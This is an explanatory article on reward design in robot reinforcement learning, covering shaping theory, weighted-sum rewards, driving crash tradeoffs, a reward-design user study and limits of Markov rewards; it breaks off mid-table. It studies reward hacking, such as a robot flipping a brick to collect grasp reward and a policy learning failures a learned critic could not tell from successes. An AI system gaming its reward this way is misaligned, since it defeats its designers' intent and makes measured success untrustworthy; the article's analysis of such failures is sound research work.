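# Reward design in robot reinforcement learning: what reward functions leave out about a task

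## How a robot learns from a reward, and what its designer knows about the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, using a numerical score, called the reward, to measure success. Most physical tasks, unlike board games, have no built-in score, so in robotics an engineer usually writes a reward function. This is code that takes in what the robot has just done and returns one number, often fifty or a hundred times a second. The robot practises, mostly in simulation, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Writing the reward function is called reward design. The recurring difficulty is that the reward leaves out much of what the engineer knows about the task.

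### Pouring from a bottle

Anyone who can carry a full bottle to a mug and pour has several kinds of task knowledge. They know the goal, which is to get liquid in the mug and nowhere else. They know the limits, which are that the bottle must stay upright until it reaches the mug and must not hit the table. They know the order of steps, which is to grasp the bottle, carry it, tilt it and bring it upright again. They also know that some things are not worth trying even once, such as swinging an open bottle of boiling water sideways.

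Even before setting limits or an order of steps, a designer has to decide what counts as finishing the task, and three papers define a finished pour differently. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control Templates*, by Padalkar, Quere and colleagues, a robot arm poured two ping-pong balls from a thermos into a mug, and an attempt succeeded only if both balls landed in it. A collision, a spilled ball or running out of time counted as failure. *LabUtopia* (2025), a simulated chemistry laboratory for testing robots, requires the container to tilt far enough above the target, return to upright and then stay still for a set period. None of these conditions measures how much liquid reached the target. In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025), the goal is a fill level within a tolerance of a chosen percentage.

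### The learning problem

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (where the bottle is, how it is tilted, how much liquid remains), a set of actions (small movements of the arm), transition probabilities that describe how each action changes the state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. In current robots the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

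The robot's objective is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, the return being the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The E denotes an average over all randomness in the world and in the policy. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and that the objective gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

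Even a discount factor close to 1 can give little weight to rewards only seconds away when a robot makes many decisions a second. In *HLO-AMP*, Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to pick up, carry and set down boxes, with γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second. Ten seconds is 500 decisions, and 0.99 to the power 500 is about 0.007. A bonus of 100 points for setting the box down ten seconds from now would therefore be worth less than one point when the robot chooses its current action.

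The reward is a scalar, or single number, so the engineer has to score a spilled drop, a wasted second and a scratched table on the same scale. In the standard model, the reward is also Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the engineer computes the reward from the bottle's pose alone. An upright bottle held over the mug has the same pose before and after the pour, so any reward for holding it still after pouring also rewards the robot for holding it still and never pouring. Engineers usually fix this by adding the missing history to the state, for instance as the fill level of the mug or a memory of completed steps, such as a reward machine keeps.

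Researchers have long asked whether one number per step is enough to express a goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, discuss the "reward hypothesis" that maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

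### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward to write is a sparse one, which is given only at success or failure. The liquid-handling reward in *Uncertainty-aware Planning* is zero at every step until the plan ends. The final reward is 1 + 1/(k+1) if the predicted level has not overshot the limit, and zero if it has. Here k is the number of pouring actions, so shorter plans score slightly higher. This reward is close to a direct statement of the goal and leaves little room for misunderstanding.

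A sparse reward also gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. The policy moves the arm more or less at random, which hardly ever gets liquid into a mug. Nearly every attempt therefore returns the same score, and the robot cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless try. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that in goal-reaching tasks a learner whose initial estimates are too pessimistic may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time when actions have deterministic outcomes. Either bound could be too long for a real arm, which has continuous positions and many joints. Padalkar and colleagues' simulated arm did not learn to pour from a sparse reward alone within 1,250 episodes.

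One remedy is to keep the reward the same but start some episodes partway through the task. Sleiman and colleagues began many training episodes with the robot already halfway through picking up the box, because it was slow to discover those contact states by itself. Once the robot had learned the value of those states, the learning signal spread back to the earlier stage of approaching the box.

The more common remedy is a dense reward, which gives information at every step. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. For the pouring task, Padalkar and colleagues wrote a dense reward to compare with their own method. At each step, it gives 15 times the distance by which the thermos has moved closer to the mug. It penalizes any rotation until the thermos is within 4 cm of the mug. After that, it rewards tilting about the correct axis, penalizes tilting about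 the others, and adds a bonus of 0.2 per step for being close. The reward for success is 200.

The small bonus for closeness illustrates a risk of dense rewards, because a robot could collect it by hovering beside the mug without ever pouring. With the discount factor of 0.95 that the experimenters used, hovering forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4 points, far less than the 200 for pouring, so pouring still wins. That result depends on the particular numbers. Had the bonus been 20 per step, hovering forever would have been worth 400, and a robot that never poured would have been doing what its reward function specified.

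### Shaping that leaves the task alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that does not depend on such luck. The engineer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a rough score for how promising it is, such as nearness to the mug. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

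F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up these extra rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term before the last appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Hovering or going round in a circle earns the robot nothing extra overall.

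Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition on the final state also applies when a time limit cuts the episode short. Otherwise a robot that runs out of time beside the mug keeps the credit for getting there, and the ranking can change.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to work by Porteus in 1975. They also point out that the equal shift preserves near-optimality, which matters in practice. A policy that falls slightly short of the best under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount under the original. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the engineer assumes nothing about how the world behaves, potential differences are the only additive shaping terms guaranteed to keep the optimal policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this remains true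 when the guarantee only has to hold for a much smaller set of possible dynamics.

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee faster learning. Many algorithms maintain Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora proved that, for these algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial Q-values. It therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and that guess can be unhelpful. Müller and Kudenko tested shaping in a 25-by-25 grid world, using the true optimal value of each state as its potential. Learners whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 still had not converged after 100,000 steps, while one whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly.

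Shaping can also penalise a robot for moving the right way, because robots move only a little between decisions. Let the potential be 1 minus the distance to the mug in metres, and let γ be 0.99. If a hand 30 cm away moves 5 mm closer, the potential rises from 0.700 to 0.705, but F = 0.99 × 0.705 − 0.700, which is about −0.002, a small penalty. The theorem still holds because the rewards add up correctly over the whole task, but the first rewards the robot learns from have the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential produces some errors of this kind.

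In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated running humanoid. They took three common shaping terms, for torso orientation, body height and leg joint positions, and added them either directly or as potential differences. Using potentials made learning only marginally faster, but it made the results far less sensitive to the terms' weights, which were varied from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. Heavily weighted direct terms made the robot run worse. Even at the tuned weights, the direct height term made holding the target height part of the task. With a target of 0.60 m, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m with direct shaping and 0.639 m with potential-based shaping.

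Training was unstable when the shaping term used the discount that the theory requires, so they set γ to 1 there while keeping 0.99 for the return. The shaping terms then no longer cancel completely when summed. What remains is the direct version of the term at about one hundredth of its weight, which may be why giving up the formal guarantee did so little harm.

### The usual form: a weighted sum

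Most robot rewards do not have this form. Jeon and colleagues say as much of the successful cases in robotics. The typical reward is a weighted sum,

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

in which each f measures one thing the engineer cares about and each w sets its price. Sleiman and colleagues use eleven terms for carrying boxes. The largest positive weight, 10, goes to progress in the current phase of the task, and the robot gets a further 5 per step for not having failed yet. Nearing a joint's position limit carries a weight of −10, as does a contact force above 6,000 newtons. Saturating a motor's torque carries −1 and foot slip −0.5. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) lists seventeen separate penalties beside the terms for following commanded velocities, with weights that run from −10 for the wrong body height to −0.0000002 for joint acceleration.

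The weights in a reward function are hard to interpret because each multiplies a quantity in its own units, and some quantities, such as the squared acceleration of a joint, can be very large. Engineers find the weights by trial and error rather than deriving them from the task. They train a policy, watch what it does, change a weight and train again, a process known as reward engineering.

A weighted sum also turns every limit into a penalty, which can discourage the robot from exceeding the limit but can't forbid it. Sleiman and colleagues' reward penalized torque saturation during training, but when their robot lifted a 7 kg box in the real world, three of its joints exceeded their rated torque, the waist by 16 percent.

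### Two jobs for one number

Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sorg, distinguish a reward's role in defining the task from its role in providing "bread crumbs" that help a learner find a solution. A sparse reward for liquid in the mug defines the task, while a reward for each centimetre of approach helps the robot learn it. Potential-based shaping keeps these roles separate because it can change how the robot learns without changing which behaviour is best. An ordinary weighted sum mixes them, as in Jeon and colleagues' baseline reward, where only two of the eight terms concern the task of running at the commanded speed. The rest encourage smooth and efficient motion or discourage the robot from reaching its physical limits.

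Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. This is sound advice, but the two are not always easy to separate. If the designer only cares about spillage, keeping a bottle upright is a "how", because a robot that carried it tilted without spilling would also succeed. But if the bottle holds acid and a person is standing nearby, keeping it upright is part of the "what". The designer has to decide which applies, and a reward term with a weight of −1 does not record that decision.

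Criticisms of reward functions tend to mix four complaints that need separate evidence. First, the task may be inexpressible, meaning that no Markov reward over the available states ranks behaviours as the designer would, as with the bottle whose pose is the same before and after pouring. Second, a suitable reward may exist, but the engineer wrote a different one, perhaps with too large a bonus for hovering. Third, the reward may be hard to learn from, like a sparse reward that an untrained arm never reaches. Fourth, the reward may be unsafe to learn from. Padalkar and colleagues point out that when a limit exists only as a penalty in the reward, the robot can learn it only by violating it. Training in simulation makes those violations much less dangerous, but it cannot make an inexpressible task expressible or correct a badly chosen weight.

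## How hand-written rewards go wrong

An engineer can write a bad reward even for a task that a good reward could describe well. The errors are usually small, such as a term that measures the wrong point on an object or a weight that is too low. The robot then learns whatever the code rewards, which may look enough like the task that nobody notices the mistake for some time.

### Stacking one brick on another

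In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The task breaks down into reaching, grasping and stacking, which depend on one another because the arm can only stack a brick that it has picked up in a sensible way.

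A sparse reward of 1 for success was enough to teach the arm to grasp, or to stack when the brick started in its gripper. On the full task the same kind of reward taught it nothing. The researchers therefore wrote a composite reward, which increases at each stage:

| Stage | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Moving towards the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
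| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying it towards the second brick | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They tried these terms in several combinations. With rewards for grasping and stacking only, the arm slowly learned to grasp. When they added the reward for having its fingers around the brick, the arm learned to grasp much faster but still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also included the two terms that rise as the gripper nears the first brick and as the held brick nears the second. The final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starts.

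Popov and colleagues list three failures they ran into while designing the reward terms. In one, the arm learned a grasp that earned the early rewards but was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, it flipped the brick over, because the code calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick".

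The brick flip is often cited as an example of a robot outwitting its designers, although the paper mentions it in only half a sentence. The grasping term measured height instead of grasping, on the assumption that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. That assumption holds when the whole brick is that high, but tipping a brick can raise one point on it while another part stays on the table.

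The failure to stack has a different cause, which can be worked out from the published reward values. With 100 steps left and no discounting, holding the brick up earns at least 0.25 × 100 = 25 points. A successful stack earns 95 points if the robot gets no reward for five steps after letting go and then 1 point a step for the remaining 95. If a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards, trying to stack has a higher expected reward than holding only when it succeeds more than 25/95 of the time, or about 26 percent. Close to the second brick, where holding earns nearly 0.5 a step, the threshold rises to about 53 percent. A policy that has barely begun to learn will succeed far less often than that, so training pushes it towards holding on.

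The sparse reward described the task correctly, and the terms that caused the three failures were there only to help the arm learn. When Popov and colleagues started attempts at random points along the path of a trained controller, the arm learned the full task from the sparse reward alone within a million steps. But starting partway requires a controller or a human demonstrator who can already do the task, which an engineer facing a new task may not have.

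### Reward hacking and failure to learn

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". The brick flip fits this definition. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that the term unfairly blames the learner, because the learner has correctly optimised a flawed function.

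A robot that exploits a loophole in its reward can look much like one that has failed to learn, since both leave the bricks unstacked. To tell them apart, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the robot's actual behaviour with the return of the same behaviour changed just enough to remove the fault. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. An arm that flips the brick earns more than one that leaves it lying flat, so the flip exploits a loophole. With the published values, an arm that holds the brick for 100 steps earns 25 points, while stacking would have earned 95. Not stacking is therefore a failure to learn, even though the reward's design made it likely.

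More training, better exploration or easier starting positions may help a robot that has failed to learn. If the reward has a loophole, however, more training only makes the robot better at exploiting it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging task performance separately from the reward. In reward hacking, the reward rises but task performance does not, whereas a bug in the robot's observations tends to make learning unstable or impossible.

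Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. One of their examples is a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained in 2024. Simulations of this kind normally end an attempt when the torso drops below a certain height. Batra's team removed that rule and searched for as many different gaits as possible, classifying them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The humanoid fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Besides saving computing time, the height rule had been the only part of the setup that required the humanoid to stay upright.

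### Two cases from 2026

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose reward he took partly from another robot's configuration. The other robot turned using its hips, so he removed that configuration's penalty on waist rotation. On rough terrain, the new robot then twisted its waist to the 45-degree limit and kept it there at every step.

The policy with the twisted waist had an average reward of 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy, and fell in 2.8 percent of attempts instead of 5.3 percent. The rewards are not strictly comparable because the two reward functions differ, but the fall rates are. An engineer who followed the advice to log a real measure of the task, and chose falls, would have preferred the policy with the twisted waist. Bora explains that when no reward term covers a joint, slight side effects of the other terms determine where it goes.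 If those effects always push in the same direction, the joint moves until it hits its stop.

The same robot also crept forwards when commanded to stand still. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the actual speed and σ was 0.5 m/s. At a drift of 0.2 m/s, the robot still receives 0.85 of the maximum reward. The curve is flat at its peak, so the loss from a very slow drift grows in proportion to v², while any benefit from drifting, such as easier balance, grows in proportion to v. At low enough speeds, the benefit always exceeds the loss. Bora added a penalty of 1.5v whenever the command was zero, so that the loss also grew in proportion to v, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

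Bora's results come from one training run in simulation, so they show how such errors arise but are little evidence of how common they are. He also reports a failure that no reward could have fixed. He tried to train the robot to lift one leg by imitating a reference motion, but seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration all failed to get it to stand on one leg. The reference motion put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that followed it would have toppled.

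Engineers can avoid writing some of these terms by using a trained model to judge the robot from images, but this has its own loopholes. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot policy to open a drawer, using one such model, Robometer, as the source of reward. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1 percent. Both rates rose in all five training runs. In five further runs, where the reward came from the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not change. Wrong-object failures probably rose under Robometer because it could not distinguish them from successes. In one set of attempts, its test for success passed 89 percent of the wrong-object failures and only 73 percent of the real successes.

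The drawer case also shows why a rising success rate is weak evidence that a reward is sound. The policy got better at the task, but it also learned a particular way of failing, which anyone tracking only the success rate would have missed.

### The price of a crash

A driving reward usually adds points for progress and deducts points for collisions. The weights determine how much extra distance makes up for a crash. Knox and colleagues worked out this tradeoff for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked.

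Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues reviewed give the crash the higher return. One of the seven, from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets about 501 points and a parked car gets none. A car that finishes the route gets 1,003, so crashing does lower the return, but almost entirely because the car misses the second half of the route. Another of the seven was written for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

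The remaining two put the three drives in the right order, but that is a weak test. One of them, by Isele and colleagues (2018), was for crossing intersections. It deducts 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre path, a safe crossing in 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds. The returns, without discounting, are then:

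- crossing safely: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- staying parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- crashing halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

Let p be the share of safe crossings at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835

This is about 5.06 safe crossings for every crash. Adding the half crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 path lengths of 0.02 km each, or about 0.11 km. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

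The exchange rate also depends on details outside the reward function. Isele's team used a 60-second limit for intersections with blocked views. If a safe crossing still takes 4 seconds, the parked car's return falls to −3 and the break-even point drops to one crash every 47 metres, so with the longer time limit a car can crash more often and still score better than a parked one. Yet only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, and Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors.

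By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine reward functions. The estimate rests on assumed speeds and path lengths, and it leaves out the discounting of future rewards that most of the papers used in training. Still, only very large errors in these assumptions would close a gap of that size.

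With a collision penalty of C, Isele's reward breaks even at (C − 0.9)/1.8 safe crossings per crash. For the break-even point to match the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one crash per 2,000 km, or about 100,000 crossings, C would have to be around 180,000 instead of 10.

Engineers avoid writing such a number for a practical reason. Early in training the car crashes constantly, and with a penalty that large it would learn to stay parked and get no more practice. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they think engineers should address it in the training procedure. The engineer could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either method would leave a record of the true reward, which was usually missing from the papers they reviewed. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping terms, for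 example for staying in the centre of the lane, and none of the eight papers with shaping terms that they examined in detail explicitly separated these terms from the true reward.

### What thirty experts wrote

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards said they had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process by asking 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very simple task. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. A thorough course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

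The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is for the learner, a simulated character, to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour and could train as many learners as they liked.

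A reward of 1 point whenever the learner is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 97 percent of participants added shaping.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward that failed to specify the task. These rewards had the wrong optimal policy in at least one arrangement of food and water, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing. Most of them worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. In the easier arrangements, 83 percent of the rewards were valid.

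Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to participants ranking the four conditions from worst to best and giving each a number to match, which 83 percent did. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. The learner adds up its rewards over time, so under these numbers the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems reasonable. At the water, the learner collects 0.3 points for each step on which it is hungry but not thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, it has a 61 percent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, after which it loses a point at every step until it gets back to the water. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

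Participants also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one learning algorithm and its settings so that they worked less well with others. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier arrangements. They used three standard algorithms to retrain learners on every reward each person had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), an earlier reward clearly outperformed the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

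The criterion for overfitting was fairly easy to meet. An earlier reward had to outscore a later one by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four extra steps without hunger in each 200-step episode, using any of three algorithms. The larger computer experiments in the same paper are more convincing. Booth and colleagues scored 5,196 reward functions with the same algorithm at two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical order. When they compared algorithms instead, using 107 rewards that participants had written, the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25.

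The study covers only one task on a small grid. Rewards for robots are far more complicated, and more terms create more ways to get the balance wrong, so there is little reason to expect better results on a robot. The study also suggests that a reward copied from a published paper may work worse with a different algorithm.

### Would better checks be enough?

There is a good case that these are errors of skill, which training and better checks could fix. Comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic, and it would have flagged seven of the nine driving rewards before anyone trained a policy. Popov and colleagues found and replaced their faulty terms, and Bora fixed both the waist and the drift. Many of Booth's participants made the same mistake about accumulated reward, which a teacher could explain in ten minutes. The field has put little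 effort into such teaching. Knox and colleagues found only four paragraphs on designing rewards in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that work on autonomous driving still puts too little emphasis on the subject.

These checks only work where the designer already knows the right answer. Anyone can say that crashing is worse than staying parked, but few people could say how many kilometres per crash are acceptable, or how much passenger discomfort is worth a minute saved. Knox and colleagues soon found problems when they tried to write some reward terms for driving themselves. For example, if the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They suggest expressing every term in money. The US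 Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but other effects of driving have no official price.

Someone also has to think of each check, and a list of every joint angle, contact and sound that might go wrong would be very long. Nobody would have found the twisted waist by looking at rewards and falls. Learning from human feedback does not remove this difficulty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests ways to correct a faulty reward using preferences between examples of behaviour. In one test, a robot on a grid is supposed to visit tomato plants, but the faulty reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. One repair method took its examples from the robot's current policy, so it kept correcting the reward in one region of the grid and the robot's performance did not improve. Such methods can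 work well when the faulty reward already leads the robot to make meaningful progress towards the goal.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that experienced developers expect most reward functions to contain loopholes, and that new ones "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". Their evidence is 26 anecdotes chosen because they were surprising, so it cannot show how often a carefully checked reward fails. But many of the anecdotes come from leading laboratories, which makes the problem hard to attribute to inexperience.

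Even a reward that passed every check would still trade crashes off against progress. With a crash penalty of 180,000 instead of 10, enough progress could still outweigh a crash, even if the designer believes the car must never hit a pedestrian to save time.

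## Which tasks a single reward number can express

According to the reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004, a designer can express any goal as a reward, even the requirement that a car must never hit a pedestrian to save time. In the wording Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, pursuing any goal or purpose amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

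The reward hypothesis doesn't specify what it means for a reward to express a goal, and most of the dispute is about that. The hypothesis is almost trivially true if a task is a single way of behaving, but provably false if a task is a ranking of all the ways a robot might behave.

### What counts as a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer called Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner called Bob, who receives only the reward. They ask whether Alice can always find a Markov reward for her task in an environment with finitely many states and actions. They use three definitions of a task:

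- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts the policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the task if all the good policies tie for the highest expected return and every bad policy gets less. In a looser version the good policies need not tie, as long as each of them beats every bad one.
- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks some or all of the policies, and their expected returns must follow her ranking.
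- An ordering of trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Alice ranks the runs themselves, for instance by putting those that reach the goal safely within thirty steps at the top.

These definitions let Alice do more than name the best behaviour. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" describes the best policy but does not distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting cell.

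These distinctions matter in practice because robot training seldom finds the best possible policy, so a reward also has to rank the flawed policies that training might produce instead. For this reason, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a task as an ordering of all policies, which is the hardest of these definitions to satisfy with a single reward.

### A task with no reward

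Abel and colleagues' simplest example of an inexpressible task is "always move in the same direction". Suppose a robot can move left, right, up or down on a floor of square tiles. Its state is the tile it is on, and it may start on any tile. The acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down".

Suppose some Markov reward made all four optimal. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return available from tile s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a there and behaving optimally afterwards. Since "always left" and "always up" are both optimal from every tile, Q\*(s, left) = Q\*(s, up) = V\*(s) for every s.

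A policy that goes left on some tiles and up on others is also optimal, because every action it chooses has a Q\* equal to V\* and so loses no return. But a robot following this policy climbs in a staircase, which the task forbids. Any Markov reward that makes the straight lines optimal also makes the staircases optimal, so no Markov reward expresses the task.

Skalse and Abate generalize this argument. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward only if it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. No reward can therefore express a task that allows some combinations of these actions across states and forbids others.

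The difficulty arises because the state doesn't include the direction the robot has been going. If the robot always started on the same tile in the middle of the floor, its position would show that direction, and a reward could produce straight lines. It would give 0 for moving directly away from the starting tile along its row or column, and −1 for any other move. Abel and colleagues have another example in which position doesn't show the direction even with a fixed start. A robot has to go all the way round a central block, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both routes use the same tiles, so any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to shuttle between two neighbouring tiles forever.

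Allowing the good policies to have different returns does not rescue every task of this kind. Suppose a robot packs a box with two parts. It picks a red or a blue part at station 1 and again at station 2, and the box must contain one of each colour. The state records only which station the robot is at. Call the rewards for the two colours r₁ and b₁ at station 1, and r₂ and b₂ at station 2, with any discount already applied. The returns are:

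- good boxes: r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂
- bad boxes: r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂

The two good returns have the same sum as the two bad ones, r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, so the good boxes cannot both be worth more than both bad boxes. Abel and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that each of their three definitions includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The looser definition does help if the box instead needs at least one red part. A reward of 1 for each red part then ranks all three good boxes above the all-blue one. If the three good boxes had to tie, r₁ would have to equal b₁ and r₂ would have to equal b₂, so the all-blue box would tie with them too.

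### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a given task has a suitable reward, and outputs one if it does. For each policy, the algorithm computes how often the robot is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its unknown reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming then finds the rewards that satisfy the inequalities by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

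The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's description of the task, but that description can be enormous. A 5-by-5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about a million billion, and a full ranking has to list every one. The algorithm also needs the exact transition probabilities. It is useful for theory, but nobody could run it on a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

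Abel and colleagues measured how common inexpressible tasks are by running the test on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sampled tasks could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the counterexamples are not isolated cases, but it is a poor guide to robotics, because people rarely want a robot to follow any one of a random set of policies.

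### Several objectives and one number

Skalse and Abate study tasks that engineers are more likely to want. They suppose that the designer has several reward functions, R₁ to Rₖ, for things like speed and breakage. The designer also has some rule for combining the expected returns into a ranking of all policies. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum,

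R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ.

The theorem holds because every expected return is a linear function of the visit counts. If a single reward's return depends only on the k separate returns, it must also be a linear function of them. The weighted sum that engineers already use is therefore the only option, and if no set of weights can reproduce a rule, no single reward can express it. The theorem assumes that the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount stay the same.

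Thresholds are one kind of rule that weights cannot reproduce. Suppose a warehouse robot should move as many parcels as it can while damaging no more than one per shift on average, and training could produce any of three policies:

| Policy | Parcels moved per shift | Parcels damaged per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 880 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 960 | 1.3 |

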